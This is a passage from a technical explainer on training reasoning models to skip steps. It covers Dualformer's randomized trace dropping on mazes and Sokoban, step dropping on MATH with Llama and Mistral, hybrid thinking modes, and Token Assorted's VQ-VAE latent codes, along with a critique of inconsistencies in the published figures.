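| Level 4 | The whole trace | Nothing | 0 |

Thirty per cent of five clauses is one and a half, so Level 3 typically leaves three or four clauses here (9 or 12 tokens). The plan's 12 tokens stay in the response at every level.

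Levels 1 and 2 mostly delete tokens that repeat something or that a reader could work out from the maze, while Level 3 deletes cells. In the example above, (0, 1) is missing, although every route from the start passes through it, and the trace jumps from (0, 2) to (0, 0), which is not a neighbour. A model trained on such traces has to get from one listed cell to the next without writing down the cell between them.

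The deleted tokens leave no gap or marker, so Dualformer learns to predict the next token of a shorter text. Unlike Nolte and colleagues' model, it doesn't have to fill in missing tokens.

### A new draw for every use

A program draws the level at random, with different probabilities for the two domains.

| Domain | Complete | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 45% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 5% |
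| Sokoban | 70% | 5% | 10% | 10% | 5% |

Su and colleagues tried these two sets and a third that left 80% of traces complete, and for each domain kept the one that gave the lowest error on held-out examples.

The program makes a new draw each time a maze comes up in training, which happens 64 times for each of the 100,000 mazes. The model therefore sees a typical maze about 29 times with the complete trace, 11 times at each of Levels 1 to 3, and three times with the plan alone. About 96% of the mazes appear without a trace at least once, compared with about 5% if the researchers had fixed one level per maze in advance. Level 3 also deletes different clauses each time, so the model rarely gets the chance to memorise a particular shortened trace.

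Only about 320,000 of the 6.4 million training examples (5%) have plan-only responses. The solution-only model, the baseline for fast mode, trained on 6.4 million plan-only examples.

### Choosing the mode with one token

Every response with a trace begins with the token "create", and every response without one begins with "plan". A user can therefore choose slow or fast mode by supplying the first token, with no further training or special instruction. If the user doesn't supply it, the model generates that token too, which Su and colleagues call auto mode. Some earlier systems used two separate networks for fast and slow answers and a controller to choose between them.

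Su and colleagues give an example from a 15 × 15 maze. After "plan", Dualformer wrote a path of 17 positions, which takes 51 tokens. After "create", it first wrote 47 create clauses with their costs, 235 tokens in all, and then the same path. It wrote no close clauses.

The user cannot choose the dropping level in slow mode, but the next few tokens determine it in much the same way. In the 3 × 3 maze, a cost after "create 0 2" means that the trace includes costs, and "close" after "create 0 2 c0 c3" means that it is complete. The model samples these tokens randomly too, so 64 slow answers to one maze will normally include both complete and shortened traces.

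### Results on mazes

Su and colleagues gave Dualformer the same number of parameters as its baselines. These are the results on 1,000 new 30 × 30 mazes, with 64 answers per maze.

| Model | Optimal rate | At least three optimal plans | Solved | Average trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dualformer, fast | 80.0% | 66.0% | 91.8% | none |
| Solution-only | 30.0% | 26.0% | 54.1% | none |
| Dualformer, slow | 97.6% | 93.2% | 99.5% | 854 tokens |
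| Search-augmented | 93.3% | 82.4% | 95.9% | 1,538 tokens |
| Dualformer, auto | 96.6% | 92.1% | 98.4% | 617 tokens |

In fast mode, Dualformer finds a shortest plan for more than two and a half times as many mazes as the solution-only model, even though it was trained to write plans directly only a twentieth as often. As mazes grow from 15 × 15 to 30 × 30, its optimal rate in this mode falls from 91.8% to 80.0%, while the solution-only model's falls by more than half. Training on searches seems to help the model even when it doesn't write one.

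Producing a trace still helps on large mazes, where slow mode beats fast mode by almost 18 points. Across the four maze sizes, slow mode's traces are 44% to 51% shorter than the search-augmented model's. Slow mode also has a higher optimal rate at every size, though by less than a point on 20 × 20 mazes. For this kind of task, shortening the trace did not reduce accuracy on the published measures.

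Some entries in the published tables cannot be right. On 25 × 25 mazes, slow mode has an optimal rate of 99.9% but a solved rate of only 99.7%, even though every optimal plan also solves the maze. For the search-augmented model on 30 × 30 mazes, Su and colleagues report an average of 7.60 distinct correct plans per maze, the same number they report for 15 × 15 mazes. The same kind of model averaged 18.85 on 25 × 25 mazes, so the 7.60 looks like a copying error. This matters a little because they cite the 7.60 figure as evidence that Searchformer's answers lack variety, one of their reasons for building Dualformer. But these errors are far too small to explain the gap in fast mode.

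### Results on Sokoban

In slow mode, Dualformer solves 94.5% of the Sokoban puzzles optimally with an average trace of 1,482 tokens, while the search-augmented model solves 92.9% with an average of 3,600. Three rounds of bootstrapping shortened the search-augmented model's average trace by only 9% and required extra sampling, whereas Dualformer is trained in a single run without it. But the bootstrapped model was more reliable, finding at least three optimal plans for 91.4% of puzzles, compared with 87.6% for Dualformer.

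Auto mode reaches 94.0% with only 494 tokens. For fast mode, Su and colleagues report an optimal rate of 97.3% and a solved rate of 94.8%, which is impossible because every puzzle solved optimally is also solved. The two figures are probably swapped. Swapping them back would put fast mode in line with the other two modes, and its plan-quality score of 0.970 would no longer exceed the share of puzzles it solved.

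If so, writing out a search does not raise Dualformer's optimal rate on these small puzzles. Training on searches still seems to help, because the model trained only on solutions reaches just 86.8%.

### How often the model skips the trace

Once the model has drawn "create" as its first token in auto mode, it continues exactly as it would in slow mode, so its traces for that maze will be equally long on average. The overall average is lower in auto mode because some answers have no trace. On 30 × 30 mazes, the average trace length was 617 in auto mode and 854 in slow mode, so roughly 28% of the answers were fast. In Sokoban, the averages were 494 and 1,482, so about two thirds were fast. These are estimates, since the share of fast answers can vary from task to task, but both are far above the 5% of training responses that contained only a plan.

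The loss function may explain the difference. Lehnert and colleagues divide each example's loss by the length of the response, and Su and colleagues reused most of their training set-up. If Su and colleagues kept this division, it would push the model towards short responses.

Suppose a 30 × 30 maze has a plan of 120 tokens and a complete trace of 1,538 tokens, half of which is create clauses. When the model learns the first token, the plan-only response counts about 14 times as much as the complete one. If all five kinds of response are weighted this way, a model that learned its training data perfectly would start with "plan" about 27% of the time, close to the 28% above.

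The weighting would also help explain why slow-mode traces are so short. On 30 × 30 mazes, they are on average 44.5% shorter than complete traces. If the model wrote complete and shortened traces as often as it saw them in training, the average reduction would be at most 35%, because create clauses make up at least half of any A* trace.

Su and colleagues also looked at whether the model adapts its mode to the task's difficulty. They sampled 64 answers in auto mode for each of 1,000 mazes in which walls filled between 30% and 50% of the cells. The share of slow answers rose with both wall density and maze size.

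The share of slow answers may rise because the model thinks longer about harder problems, or because the researchers counted only answers with a working plan. If fast answers fail more often on hard mazes, more of them drop out of the count, and the share of slow answers rises even if the model starts with "plan" as often as before. Su and colleagues mention both explanations. For maze size, the average trace lengths support the second. Auto mode's average is 80% of slow mode's on 15 × 15 mazes and 72% on 30 × 30 mazes, which suggests that the model writes a trace slightly less often on the larger ones. A similar comparison could settle the question for wall density.

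### Mazes with too few walls

All of these test mazes resemble the training mazes. Su and colleagues also took a model trained on 20 × 20 mazes, with walls in 30% to 50% of the cells, and tested it in slow mode at other wall densities.

| Wall density | Solved | Optimal rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 30% | 100% | 97% |
| 40% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 60% | 72% | 68% |

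The drop at 60% is unsurprising, since those mazes are both unfamiliar and hard. The zeros are more striking because a grid with few walls is easy for a person, who can usually head straight for the goal and step around the odd obstacle. Any plan that reached the goal would have counted as solved, but Dualformer produced none in 64 attempts at each maze, so training on 100,000 mazes had not taught it a general method of finding paths.

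Su and colleagues suspect that the prompt, which lists every wall, becomes too short. At a density of 20%, a 20 × 20 maze has 80 walls instead of the 120 to 200 that the model saw in training. But the model found shortest plans for 100% of 20 × 10 mazes. At the usual densities, those have only 60 to 100 walls, so their prompts should be about as short, unless the researchers listed the missing half of the grid as walls. The problem may instead be that fewer walls give A* more cells to log and more ties to break.

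Su and colleagues write that they tested only 50 mazes at each density, although 97% of 50 would be 48.5 mazes.

### What best of 64 leaves out

The optimal rate counts a maze as solved if any of a model's 64 attempts is optimal, which favours models whose attempts differ. A model that repeated a single plan 64 times for each maze, and chose an optimal one for about 30% of mazes, would have an optimal rate of only that much. A model that varied its plans, each with a 5% chance of being optimal, would have a rate of 96%. Yet a user who wanted one answer would be six times as likely to get an optimal plan from the repetitive model.

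On 30 × 30 mazes, the solution-only model finds an average of 1.86 distinct correct plans per maze among its 64 answers, while Dualformer in fast mode finds 18.23. Su and colleagues count this variety as a strength and suggest that the solution-only model may have memorised plans. Variety is useful to someone who wants alternative routes, but it also raises the score. For 14% of the mazes, fast mode finds a shortest plan only once or twice. Requiring three such plans reduces its lead over the solution-only model from 50 points to 40, so these rare successes account for only a small part of the lead.

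Su and colleagues also report Success Weighted by Cost, a score meant to reflect individual answers. A wrong plan scores 0, and a correct plan scores the length of the shortest plan divided by its own length, so a 12-move plan scores 0.83 if the shortest has 10 moves. Their formula averages the scores of all 64 answers for a maze. Fast mode scores 0.906 on 30 × 30 mazes, and they conclude that each plan is close to optimal.

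An average over all 64 answers could not be that high. Fast mode produced at least three correct plans for only 85.7% of the mazes. Suppose that all 64 answers were optimal for every one of those mazes. Another 6.1% of the mazes had one or two correct plans, and the rest had none. The average could then be at most

0.857 + 0.061 × 2/64 ≈ 0.859

Lehnert and colleagues define the same score using only the best correct plan among the 64. The 0.906 fits that definition because it is just below the 91.8% of mazes solved. The score therefore seems to be another best-of-64 measure, and the accuracy of a single answer is not reported.

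The other published figures only loosely limit how often a single answer is optimal. In fast mode, it could be anywhere from 3% to 66% of the time, depending on how many of the 64 answers succeeded for each maze. For the solution-only model, the range is 1% to 26%. That model tends to repeat itself, so its true figure is probably near the top of its range, while fast mode's could be almost anywhere in its own range, so it is unclear which is more likely to find a shortest plan in one attempt. The gap between the two kinds of score can be large, as Lehnert and colleagues' figures for individual Sokoban responses showed.

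Giving both modes 64 attempts also gives slow mode far more computation. If a plan takes 120 tokens, 64 fast answers to a 30 × 30 maze take about 7,700 tokens, which is enough for only eight slow answers. The published scores do not show whether eight slow answers find a shortest plan more often than 64 fast ones, which would matter to someone with a program to check the plans.

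## Does the gain come from the dropping, and does it carry over to language models?

Dualformer's training data differ from the search-augmented model's because some responses are bare plans with no trace and others have a trace with entries missing. To separate the effects of these two differences, Su and colleagues trained control models on mixtures of complete traces and bare plans. These models also learn a fast and a slow mode, but without training on shortened traces.

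### Mixtures of complete traces and bare plans

These are the results on 30 × 30 mazes, with 64 answers per maze.

| Bare plans in the training data | Optimal rate, fast | Optimal rate, slow | Average trace, slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (search-augmented) | | 93.3% | 1,538 tokens |
| 5% | 66.3% | 96.3% | 2,022 tokens |
| 10% | 76.9% | 97.7% | 1,720 tokens |
| 20% | 55.4% | 95.0% | 1,851 tokens |
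| 40% | 43.4% | 64.3% | 1,854 tokens |
| 60% | 39.2% | 43.0% | 1,983 tokens |
| 80% | 38.0% | 47.8% | 1,648 tokens |
| 100% (solution-only) | 30.0% | | |
| Dualformer (5%, plus shortened traces) | 80.0% | 97.6% | 854 tokens |

The model trained on the mixture with 10% bare plans does almost as well as Dualformer. In fast mode it closes 47 of the 50 points between the solution-only model and Dualformer, and in slow mode the two do equally well. But its traces are twice as long as Dualformer's, and even longer than those of the model trained only on complete traces. So most of the accuracy gain comes from mixing in bare plans, while Dualformer's shorter traces come from the dropping.

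Dropping probably adds a little accuracy in fast mode too. The 3.1-point lead on these mazes is within the margin of error for 1,000 mazes, but Dualformer also leads the best mixture at the other three maze sizes, by 2.0 to 3.7 points. It leads the 5% mixture, which has the same share of bare plans, by almost 14 points. All three sets of dropping probabilities that Su and colleagues tried included 5% bare plans, so Dualformer might also have improved with 10%.

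Once bare plans make up more than 10% of the training mixture, adding more of them makes the direct answers worse. The 80% mixture includes bare plans 16 times as often as the 5% mixture, yet its optimal rate in fast mode is 28 points lower. Performance in slow mode also collapses, somewhere between 20% and 40%. At 60%, the model writes almost 2,000 tokens of search and does barely better than when it writes none. This would be expected if the model had learned to guess the plan from the layout of the maze and ignore its own trace, although the scores alone can't confirm this.

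The results for Sokoban are different. In fast mode, the mixtures improve as the share of bare plans rises, from 84% with 5% bare plans to 98% with 60%. The published figure for Dualformer is 97.3%, but the two Sokoban figures seem to be swapped, which would make it 94.8%. The mixtures with 40%, 50% and 60% bare plans would then all beat it. In slow mode, Dualformer's 94.5% beats every mixture. The best mixture reaches 92.7%, with traces of 3,294 tokens against Dualformer's 1,482.

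The results in Su and colleagues' appendix contradict their claim that Dualformer beats all the mixtures on all five tasks in both modes. Besides the 60% mixture in Sokoban, the 10% mixture is a tenth of a point ahead of Dualformer on 30 × 30 mazes in slow mode and ties with it on 20 × 20 mazes.

### Adding one level at a time

A second set of controls uses dropping only up to Level 1, 2 or 3. None of these models were trained on plans without traces, so they have only a slow mode.

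| Traces in the training data | Mazes 30 × 30, optimal rate | Average trace | Sokoban, optimal rate | Average trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete only | 93.3% | 1,538 tokens | 92.9% | 3,600 tokens |
| Level 1 added | 97.5% | 1,183 tokens | 94.2% | 3,000 tokens |
| Levels 1 and 2 added | 98.1% | 966 tokens | 93.9% | 2,272 tokens |
| Levels 1 to 3 added | 96.8% | 759 tokens | 95.5% | 1,638 tokens |
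| Levels 1 to 4 added (Dualformer) | 97.6% | 854 tokens | 94.5% | 1,482 tokens |

On the mazes, deleting only the close clauses (Level 1) accounts for the whole gain in accuracy. The differences between the four models with dropping are small enough to be chance. Levels 2 and 3 make the traces shorter. Level 4 makes fast mode possible but has no consistent effect on slow mode, where the traces get longer on 30 × 30 mazes and shorter in Sokoban.

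On mazes, deleting close clauses and mixing in 10% bare plans each raise the slow-mode optimal rate from 93% to just under 98%, so the gain does not depend on one recipe. Perhaps any variety in the form of the responses helps a model that gets 64 attempts.

In Sokoban, the Level 1 model was trained on shortened traces only 5% of the time. Deleting the close clauses removes at most half of a trace, so a model that matched its training data would write traces at most 2.5% shorter on average. The actual traces were 17% shorter, so the model evidently produced the short form far more often than it appeared in training, as Dualformer does with bare plans in auto mode.

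### Dropping steps from mathematics solutions

Su and colleagues also tested step dropping on two language models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They used MATH, a set of competition math problems with 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. The original solutions are terse, so they had a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, rewrite each one four times in more detail. This gave 30,000 solutions averaging six to ten steps. Each time a solution came up in training, they deleted each step with a fixed probability p, between 0.1 and 0.4.

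The language-model training has no counterpart to Level 4. Even at p = 0.4, a six-step solution loses all its steps only 0.4% of the time, so the models got almost no practice at answering directly. To get a fast answer, the researchers ended the prompt with "The answer is:".

The table gives the accuracy of a single answer and the share of problems where at least one of 20 sampled answers was correct. Trace lengths are for the single slow answer.

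| Model and training data | Slow | Trace | Fast | Slow, best of 20 | Fast, best of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original solutions | 13.1% | 290 tokens | 8.5% | 53.0% | 29.4% |
| Mistral, rewritten | 16.9% | 527 tokens | 9.6% | 59.6% | 29.8% |
| Mistral, p = 0.1 | 18.6% | 508 tokens | 11.3% | 61.6% | 32.0% |
| Mistral, p = 0.2 | 17.8% | 477 tokens | 11.2% | 61.4% | 31.9% |
| Mistral, p = 0.3 | 17.8% | 497 tokens | 11.8% | 61.9% | 31.7% |
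| Mistral, p = 0.4 | 17.0% | 434 tokens | 11.0% | 56.4% | 28.9% |
| Llama, original solutions | 13.3% | 432 tokens | 12.6% | 52.8% | 35.5% |
| Llama, rewritten | 19.7% | 548 tokens | 13.1% | 62.7% | 35.6% |
| Llama, p = 0.1 | 20.1% | 544 tokens | 13.3% | 63.4% | 36.2% |
| Llama, p = 0.2 | 20.5% | 525 tokens | 13.8% | 63.9% | 36.7% |
| Llama, p = 0.3 | 20.5% | 515 tokens | 13.5% | 63.4% | 37.5% |
| Llama, p = 0.4 | 20.4% | 490 tokens | 13.5% | 63.4% | 37.2% |

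Many of these gains are small enough to be luck in the choice of test questions. If a model's true accuracy is a, the standard error of its score on n questions is √(a(1 − a)/n). For an accuracy of 17% on 5,000 questions, that is

√(0.17 × 0.83 / 5,000) ≈ 0.53 percentage points

The standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 0.75 points, so a gain has to exceed twice that, or 1.5 points, to be significant at the usual 95% level. The threshold is about 1.2 points for scores near 10%, and 1.8 to 1.9 points for scores between 30% and 60%.

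By this standard, Mistral's single fast answers improve at all four settings, but its single slow answers improve only at p = 0.1. With 20 samples, its fast score improves at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and its slow score at 0.1 and 0.3. None of Llama's gains clearly meets the standard. The largest, 1.9 points for the fast best-of-20 score at p = 0.3, is right at the threshold.

The test is rough. All the models answered the same questions, so comparing them question by question could detect smaller gains. But Su and colleagues report one result per setting, which leaves out the variation between training runs, and they compare all four settings with the same baseline. If that baseline happened to score low, every setting would look like an improvement.

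At p = 0.4, Mistral's slow-mode best-of-20 score falls from 59.6% to 56.4%, well outside the margin of error, but its single-answer accuracy stays at the baseline.

Rewriting the solutions improved accuracy more than dropping steps from them did. It added 3.8 points for Mistral and 6.4 for Llama, though it also quadrupled the number of solutions. It also made the traces longer. Even with dropping at p = 0.4, both models write longer traces than they did after training on the original solutions. Dropping shortens the traces only modestly compared with the mazes, by about 6% for both models at p = 0.3. Up to that point, it seems to reduce accuracy very little.

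### Why a missing step can matter more than a missing clause

Deleting close clauses and costs from an A* trace removes very little information, but a step in a mathematics solution often produces a result that the next step needs. One MATH problem gives the first and seventh terms of a geometric sequence, 729 and 64, and asks for the fifth. The solution finds the common ratio, 2/3, and then computes 729 × (2/3)⁴ = 144. If the first step is missing, the model has to learn to write 2/3 without having worked it out.

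The deletions also differ in form. The first few tokens in a maze trace show whether close clauses and costs have been dropped, but in the mathematics experiment any step can be dropped, with nothing to indicate which.

The rewritten solutions can also contain errors, unlike A* traces, which are correct by construction. One of the four rewritings of the sequence problem wrongly gives the ratio as 4/9 and still arrives at 144 through further mistakes. Deleting an incorrect step like that may even help.

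The rewriting probably made dropping safer by adding filler. Another version of the same solution has eight steps, but the first restates the problem and two others check earlier results. *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports much greater damage on a different set of solutions. It removed one, two or three intermediate steps at random from the solutions in MetaMathQA, a mathematics training set, and trained Llama-3.1-8B on the result. After 200 training steps, the scores on GSM8K, a test of grade-school word problems, were:

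| Steps removed from each solution | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 67.6% |
| One | 62.8% |
| Two | 60.4% |
| Three | 39.8% |
| All but the final step | 13.7% |

The deletions in this experiment were permanent. Su and colleagues made new ones each time, so their models could still see a step that had been missing before. But they trained for only two passes, so each version of a solution appeared only twice. The amount of filler may matter more. *Mind the Gap* also describes the reverse experiment, in which a model finds gaps in existing solutions and fills them. Training on the completed solutions raised Llama's average over six mathematics tests from 43.9% to 49.7% for one training set and from 33.1% to 34.4% for another.

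In *Can Language Models Learn to Skip Steps?*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained models on a mix of complete and shortened solutions, and the models learned to give shorter answers without losing accuracy. Like bootstrapping, their method collects shorter correct solutions from the model itself over several rounds, so the model learns to skip only steps that it has already left out of a correct solution.

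Later work suggests that it matters which part of a trace is cut. *EPiC* (2025) found that removing whole thoughts at random works better than pruning individual tokens, and recommends keeping the start and end of a trace. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) also favours cutting the middle, where the steps are often redundant and have less effect on the answer.

Training on reasoning that is cut off partway can be worse than training on none. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) describes models that learned to carry out tasks on websites from a stronger model's recorded reasoning. The trained model succeeded at 41.5% of the tasks with complete reasoning and 33.6% with none. When the researchers cut each passage of reasoning to 500 characters, about half the average length, it succeeded at 31.0%, and at 250 characters,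 26.8%. A model trained on truncated reasoning may learn to stop reasoning partway through.

### Models with a switch for thinking

By 2025, several companies offered language models with a fast and a slow mode. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists Google's Gemini, OpenAI's gpt-oss, Alibaba's Qwen3 and DeepSeek V3.1. The *Hunyuan-A13B Technical Report* (2026) describes one way to build the switch. Every training example has a marked section for reasoning, which is full in the slow examples and empty in the fast ones. A tag in the prompt selects the mode, and the model uses the slow mode if there is no tag.

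This is close to mixing complete traces with bare solutions, but the resemblance doesn't show that the idea came from FAIR. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) cites both Dualformer and Token Assorted, so researchers in the field knew of them. Two other projects used random dropping itself. *Think or Not?* (2025) randomly empties the reasoning in the training data of models that answer questions about images. *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (2025) removes a random number of reasoning steps while training models that control robots, then has the robots act without writing any reasoning, roughly as Dualformer does in fast mode.

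Language models can still reason when their thinking section is switched off. Wang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. It scored 63% with thinking on, using 11,395 tokens per answer, and 24% with thinking off, using 4,062. With thinking off, the model worked through the problem in the visible answer instead, writing words like "wait" when it revised its reasoning. Another model judged answers that three sizes of Qwen3 wrote with thinking off, and found reasoning in 92% to 100% of them.

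Wang and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison similar to the one between Dualformer and the solution-only model. They trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model only on short answers and another on a mixture of long reasoning and short answers. With thinking off, the model trained on the mixture solved 77.4% of 500 MATH problems, compared with 53.1% for the other, but its average output was 2,971 tokens long rather than 430. Much of the gain may therefore come from reasoning that has moved into the answer. This can't explain Dualformer's improvement on mazes, because its fast answers contain only the positions on the path.

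A better training recipe reduces the leak. Wang and colleagues taught the model to reason first and to switch modes afterwards, using more short answers and different questions for the two modes. On the same test, this cut the average length with thinking off from 1,085 to 585 tokens and kept the accuracy. Unlike this recipe, Dualformer trains on the same maze both with and without a trace.

*Thinking Leakage* (2026) measures how much of the improvement in fast mode depends on such leaks, across three models with a switch and three methods of further training. When the researchers returned the internal activity associated with thinking to its original level, 42% to 79% of the improvement disappeared.

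### Deciding when to think, and for how long

In auto mode, Dualformer's first token determines whether it writes out a reasoning trace, and it is unclear how far that choice follows the difficulty of the maze. Later systems are trained directly to make this choice. *Ada-RS* (2026) studies a version of Qwen3-8B that calls external tools. After ordinary training on examples, the model produced wordy reasoning before about half of its calls. Selecting the training examples with a score that also rewards efficiency made it reason much less often while maintaining its accuracy.

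Another approach sets a budget before the thinking starts. In *Adaptive Thinking*, Li, Hou and colleagues build on the observation that a model's answers to the same question tend to differ when it needs to think longer. They trained a small add-on network to predict how much the answers will agree, based on the main model's internal state just after it reads the question. With budgets based on these predictions, several models used 20% to 80% fewer thinking tokens at the same accuracy.

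The most direct way to shorten reasoning is to penalise length during reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Incentivizing Dual Process Thinking for Efficient Large Language Model Reasoning* (2025) describes an early example, L1, as penalising answers that exceed a fixed length. As in bootstrapping, the model learns from its own shorter successes, but a penalty can be traded off against accuracy and doesn't require keeping only the shortest answer.

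*Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (Li, Duo and colleagues, 2026) reports answers 20% to 40% shorter with comparable or higher accuracy. A model trained only on mathematics also became more concise on programming and general-knowledge questions. In a model that fixes software over many rounds of actions, compression removed 67% of the tokens.

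Meta now uses a length penalty in a commercial model. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), the company rewards correct answers and penalises thinking time. On some tests, including the same mathematics competition, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve the problems with far fewer tokens, then improved further as it lengthened its reasoning again. The post gives no token counts and does not mention Dualformer.

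## How are the first reasoning steps replaced by latent codes?

In Token Assorted, presented at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, Su, Zhu and colleagues replaced the first part of each reasoning trace with latent codes. Each code is a token that has no meaning in ordinary language and stands for 16 tokens of reasoning text. The researchers first trained a small network to compress text into codes, then used it to rewrite the training data for a language model. Dropping steps and penalising length, by contrast, shorten a trace by making the model write less of its reasoning.

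### Compressing 16 tokens into one code

The small network is a VQ-VAE, or vector-quantized variational autoencoder. Van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu of DeepMind introduced the design in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (2017) and tried it on images, speech and video. An autoencoder learns to compress its input and rebuild it from the compressed version. In a VQ-VAE, the compressed version consists only of vectors from a fixed list, called the codebook.

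Su, Zhu and colleagues split each training example into chunks of 16 tokens. The network handles a chunk in three steps:

1. The encoder, a transformer with two layers, turns the 16 tokens into one vector.
2. The network compares this vector with every entry in the codebook and picks the nearest one. The latent code is the number of that entry.
3. The decoder, another two-layer transformer, receives the codebook entry and a vector that summarises the question. From these it tries to rebuild the 16 tokens.

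In a toy example of the second step, the codebook contains the two-dimensional vectors (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4). If the encoder's output is (3, 1), its squared distances to these entries are 10, 2 and 18. The second entry is the closest, so the chunk gets code 2 and the decoder receives (4, 0) instead of (3, 1).

This step discards a lot of detail. With 1,024 entries in the codebook, a code carries at most 10 bits, or about 0.6 bits for each token of text. That is too little to rebuild 16 arbitrary tokens, but the decoder also receives the question. Van den Oord and colleagues did something similar with recorded speech, where they gave the decoder the speaker's identity. The codes then carried mainly what the person said, and decoding them with a different speaker's identity produced the same words in another voice. By analogy, a code for a mathematics solution may not need to store the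 numbers in the question, so the same code could stand for different text in different problems.

The size of the codebook depends on the task.

| Task | Codebook entries | Most information per code |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 1,024 | 10 bits |
| Keys-Finding Maze, where the player needs keys to open coloured doors | 512 | 9 bits |
| ProntoQA and ProsQA, two sets of logic problems | 64 | 6 bits |

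These sizes come from the appendix, but in the main text Su, Zhu and colleagues give 1,024 as the size for all their experiments. They trained a separate VQ-VAE for each benchmark, so code 5 in the maze is unrelated to code 5 in mathematics. The VQ-VAE network has about 50 million parameters, while the language models they trained on the mathematics data have 1 to 8 billion.

### The loss and its three terms

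Training adjusts the encoder, the codebook and the decoder together. If x is a chunk of text, z is the encoder's output for it, and e is the nearest codebook entry, the quantity to minimise is

loss = −log p(x | e, question) + ‖sg[z] − e‖² + β × ‖z − sg[e]‖²

The double bars stand for distance, β is a constant that the researchers choose, and sg stands for stop-gradient. A gradient gives the direction in which to adjust each number in the network to change the loss fastest. Stop-gradient leaves the value inside the brackets unchanged but makes the training program treat it as a constant, so the program does not adjust it to reduce that term of the loss.

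| Term | What it measures | What it adjusts |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction loss | How improbable the original text is according to the decoder | The decoder and the encoder |
| Codebook loss | The squared distance between the entry and the encoder's output | The codebook entry |
| Commitment loss | The same squared distance, multiplied by β | The encoder |

In the toy example, the codebook loss moves the entry (4, 0) towards (3, 1), while the commitment loss moves the encoder's output (3, 1) towards (4, 0). A single distance term without stop-gradient would pull equally on both. Splitting it into two losses lets the researchers set the pull on the encoder separately, using the weight β. Van den Oord and colleagues used a β of 0.25 and found that values from 0.1 to 2 gave much the same results.

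Many chunks share each entry, so the codebook loss pulls an entry towards the average of their vectors, much as k-means clustering does. The commitment loss keeps the encoder's outputs close to the codebook entries. Without it, the outputs can grow without limit and training can fail, according to *Unsupervised speech representation learning using WaveNet autoencoders* (2019).

Su, Zhu and colleagues print the reconstruction term without its minus sign. Used as printed, their formula would train the decoder to make the original text as improbable as possible. The 2017 paper has the same error, which is almost certainly only in the printed formula. *Hierarchical Autoregressive Image Models with Auxiliary Decoders* (2019) gives the loss with the minus sign.

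### Copying gradients past the codebook

Picking the nearest entry makes the encoder hard to train. If the encoder's output moves from (3, 1) to (3.01, 1), the nearest entry is still (4, 0), so the decoder receives the same input and the reconstruction loss doesn't change. The true gradient of this loss for the encoder is therefore zero almost everywhere, so the encoder could not learn from it.

The usual solution is to ignore the choice of entry when computing gradients. The training program works out how changing the decoder's input, (4, 0), would affect the reconstruction loss, then applies that gradient unchanged to the encoder's output, (3, 1). If a smaller first number and a larger second one would reduce the loss, training pushes the encoder's output in that direction. If it reaches (1, 2.5), the nearest entry is (0, 4), and the chunk's code changes from 2 to 3.

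The gradient can be copied from the decoder's input to the encoder's output because the two have the same number of dimensions. The copy is only an approximation, since the gradient was computed at a slightly different point. *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (2021) describes the resulting gradients as biased but effective. The copied gradient also bypasses the codebook, so the codebook needs its own term in the loss.

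### From 32 tokens to two codes

Su, Zhu and colleagues used the trained VQ-VAE to prepare the language model's training data. In each example, they replaced the first m tokens of the reasoning trace with m/16 latent codes, with one marker token before the codes and another after them. They left the question, the rest of the trace and the answer as text, although they had trained the VQ-VAE on whole examples, including questions and answers.

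In the paper's illustration, m is 32, so tokens 1 to 16 become one code and tokens 17 to 32 become another. If the full trace has 100 tokens, the new one has

1 opening marker + 2 codes + 1 closing marker + 68 text tokens = 72 tokens

Replacing 32 tokens with two codes and two markers saves 28 tokens. The largest possible value of m, the number of tokens replaced, is 256. Those tokens become 16 codes and two markers, which saves 238 tokens.

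For mathematics, the language model's vocabulary grows by 1,024 codes and two markers. The training data contain only each code's number, so the model has to learn what a code means from how it is used, as it would with a new word. Training is otherwise ordinary next-token prediction. The practical advantage of a codebook is that its codes can be added to the vocabulary, whereas a vector that could take any value would need a different kind of output.

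### An average saving of about 67 tokens

For each example, Su, Zhu and colleagues draw a maximum at random from 0, 72, 128, 160, 192, 224 and 256, then draw m with equal probability from the multiples of 16 up to that maximum. They do not give the probabilities of the seven maxima.

The following table is calculated from this rule and is not a published result. It assumes that the seven maxima are equally likely, that every trace has at least 256 tokens, and that examples without codes also have no markers.

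| Maximum | Average m | Chance of no codes | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 tokens |
| 72 | 32 | 20% | 28.4 tokens |
| 128 | 64 | 11% | 58.2 tokens |
| 160 | 80 | 9% | 73.2 tokens |
| 192 | 96 | 8% | 88.2 tokens |
| 224 | 112 | 7% | 103.1 tokens |
| 256 | 128 | 6% | 118.1 tokens |
| All seven | 73.1 | 23% | 67.0 tokens |

On average, 4.6 codes and 1.5 markers replace 73.1 text tokens, which saves about 67 tokens per response. That would be 13% of a 500-token response. Shorter traces would lower the average, because a 100-token trace does not have 256 initial tokens to replace.

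According to the paper, all the maxima are multiples of 16, but 72 is not. This hardly affects the result, because m is always a multiple of 16, so a maximum of 72 works exactly like one of 64. If the intended number was 80, the average saving would be 68 tokens. The paper links to the Llama Cookbook, Meta's general code for fine-tuning its Llama models, but not to code for the replacement step, which would show which maximum was used.

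The Llama models go through the mathematics data only once, so they see each example with a single value of m, whereas Dualformer saw each maze many times. But they still see variants of the same problem with different values of m, because MetaMathQA, their main training set, contains about 155,000 examples derived from the 7,500 MATH training problems, or about 20 variants of each.

### Why the codes come first

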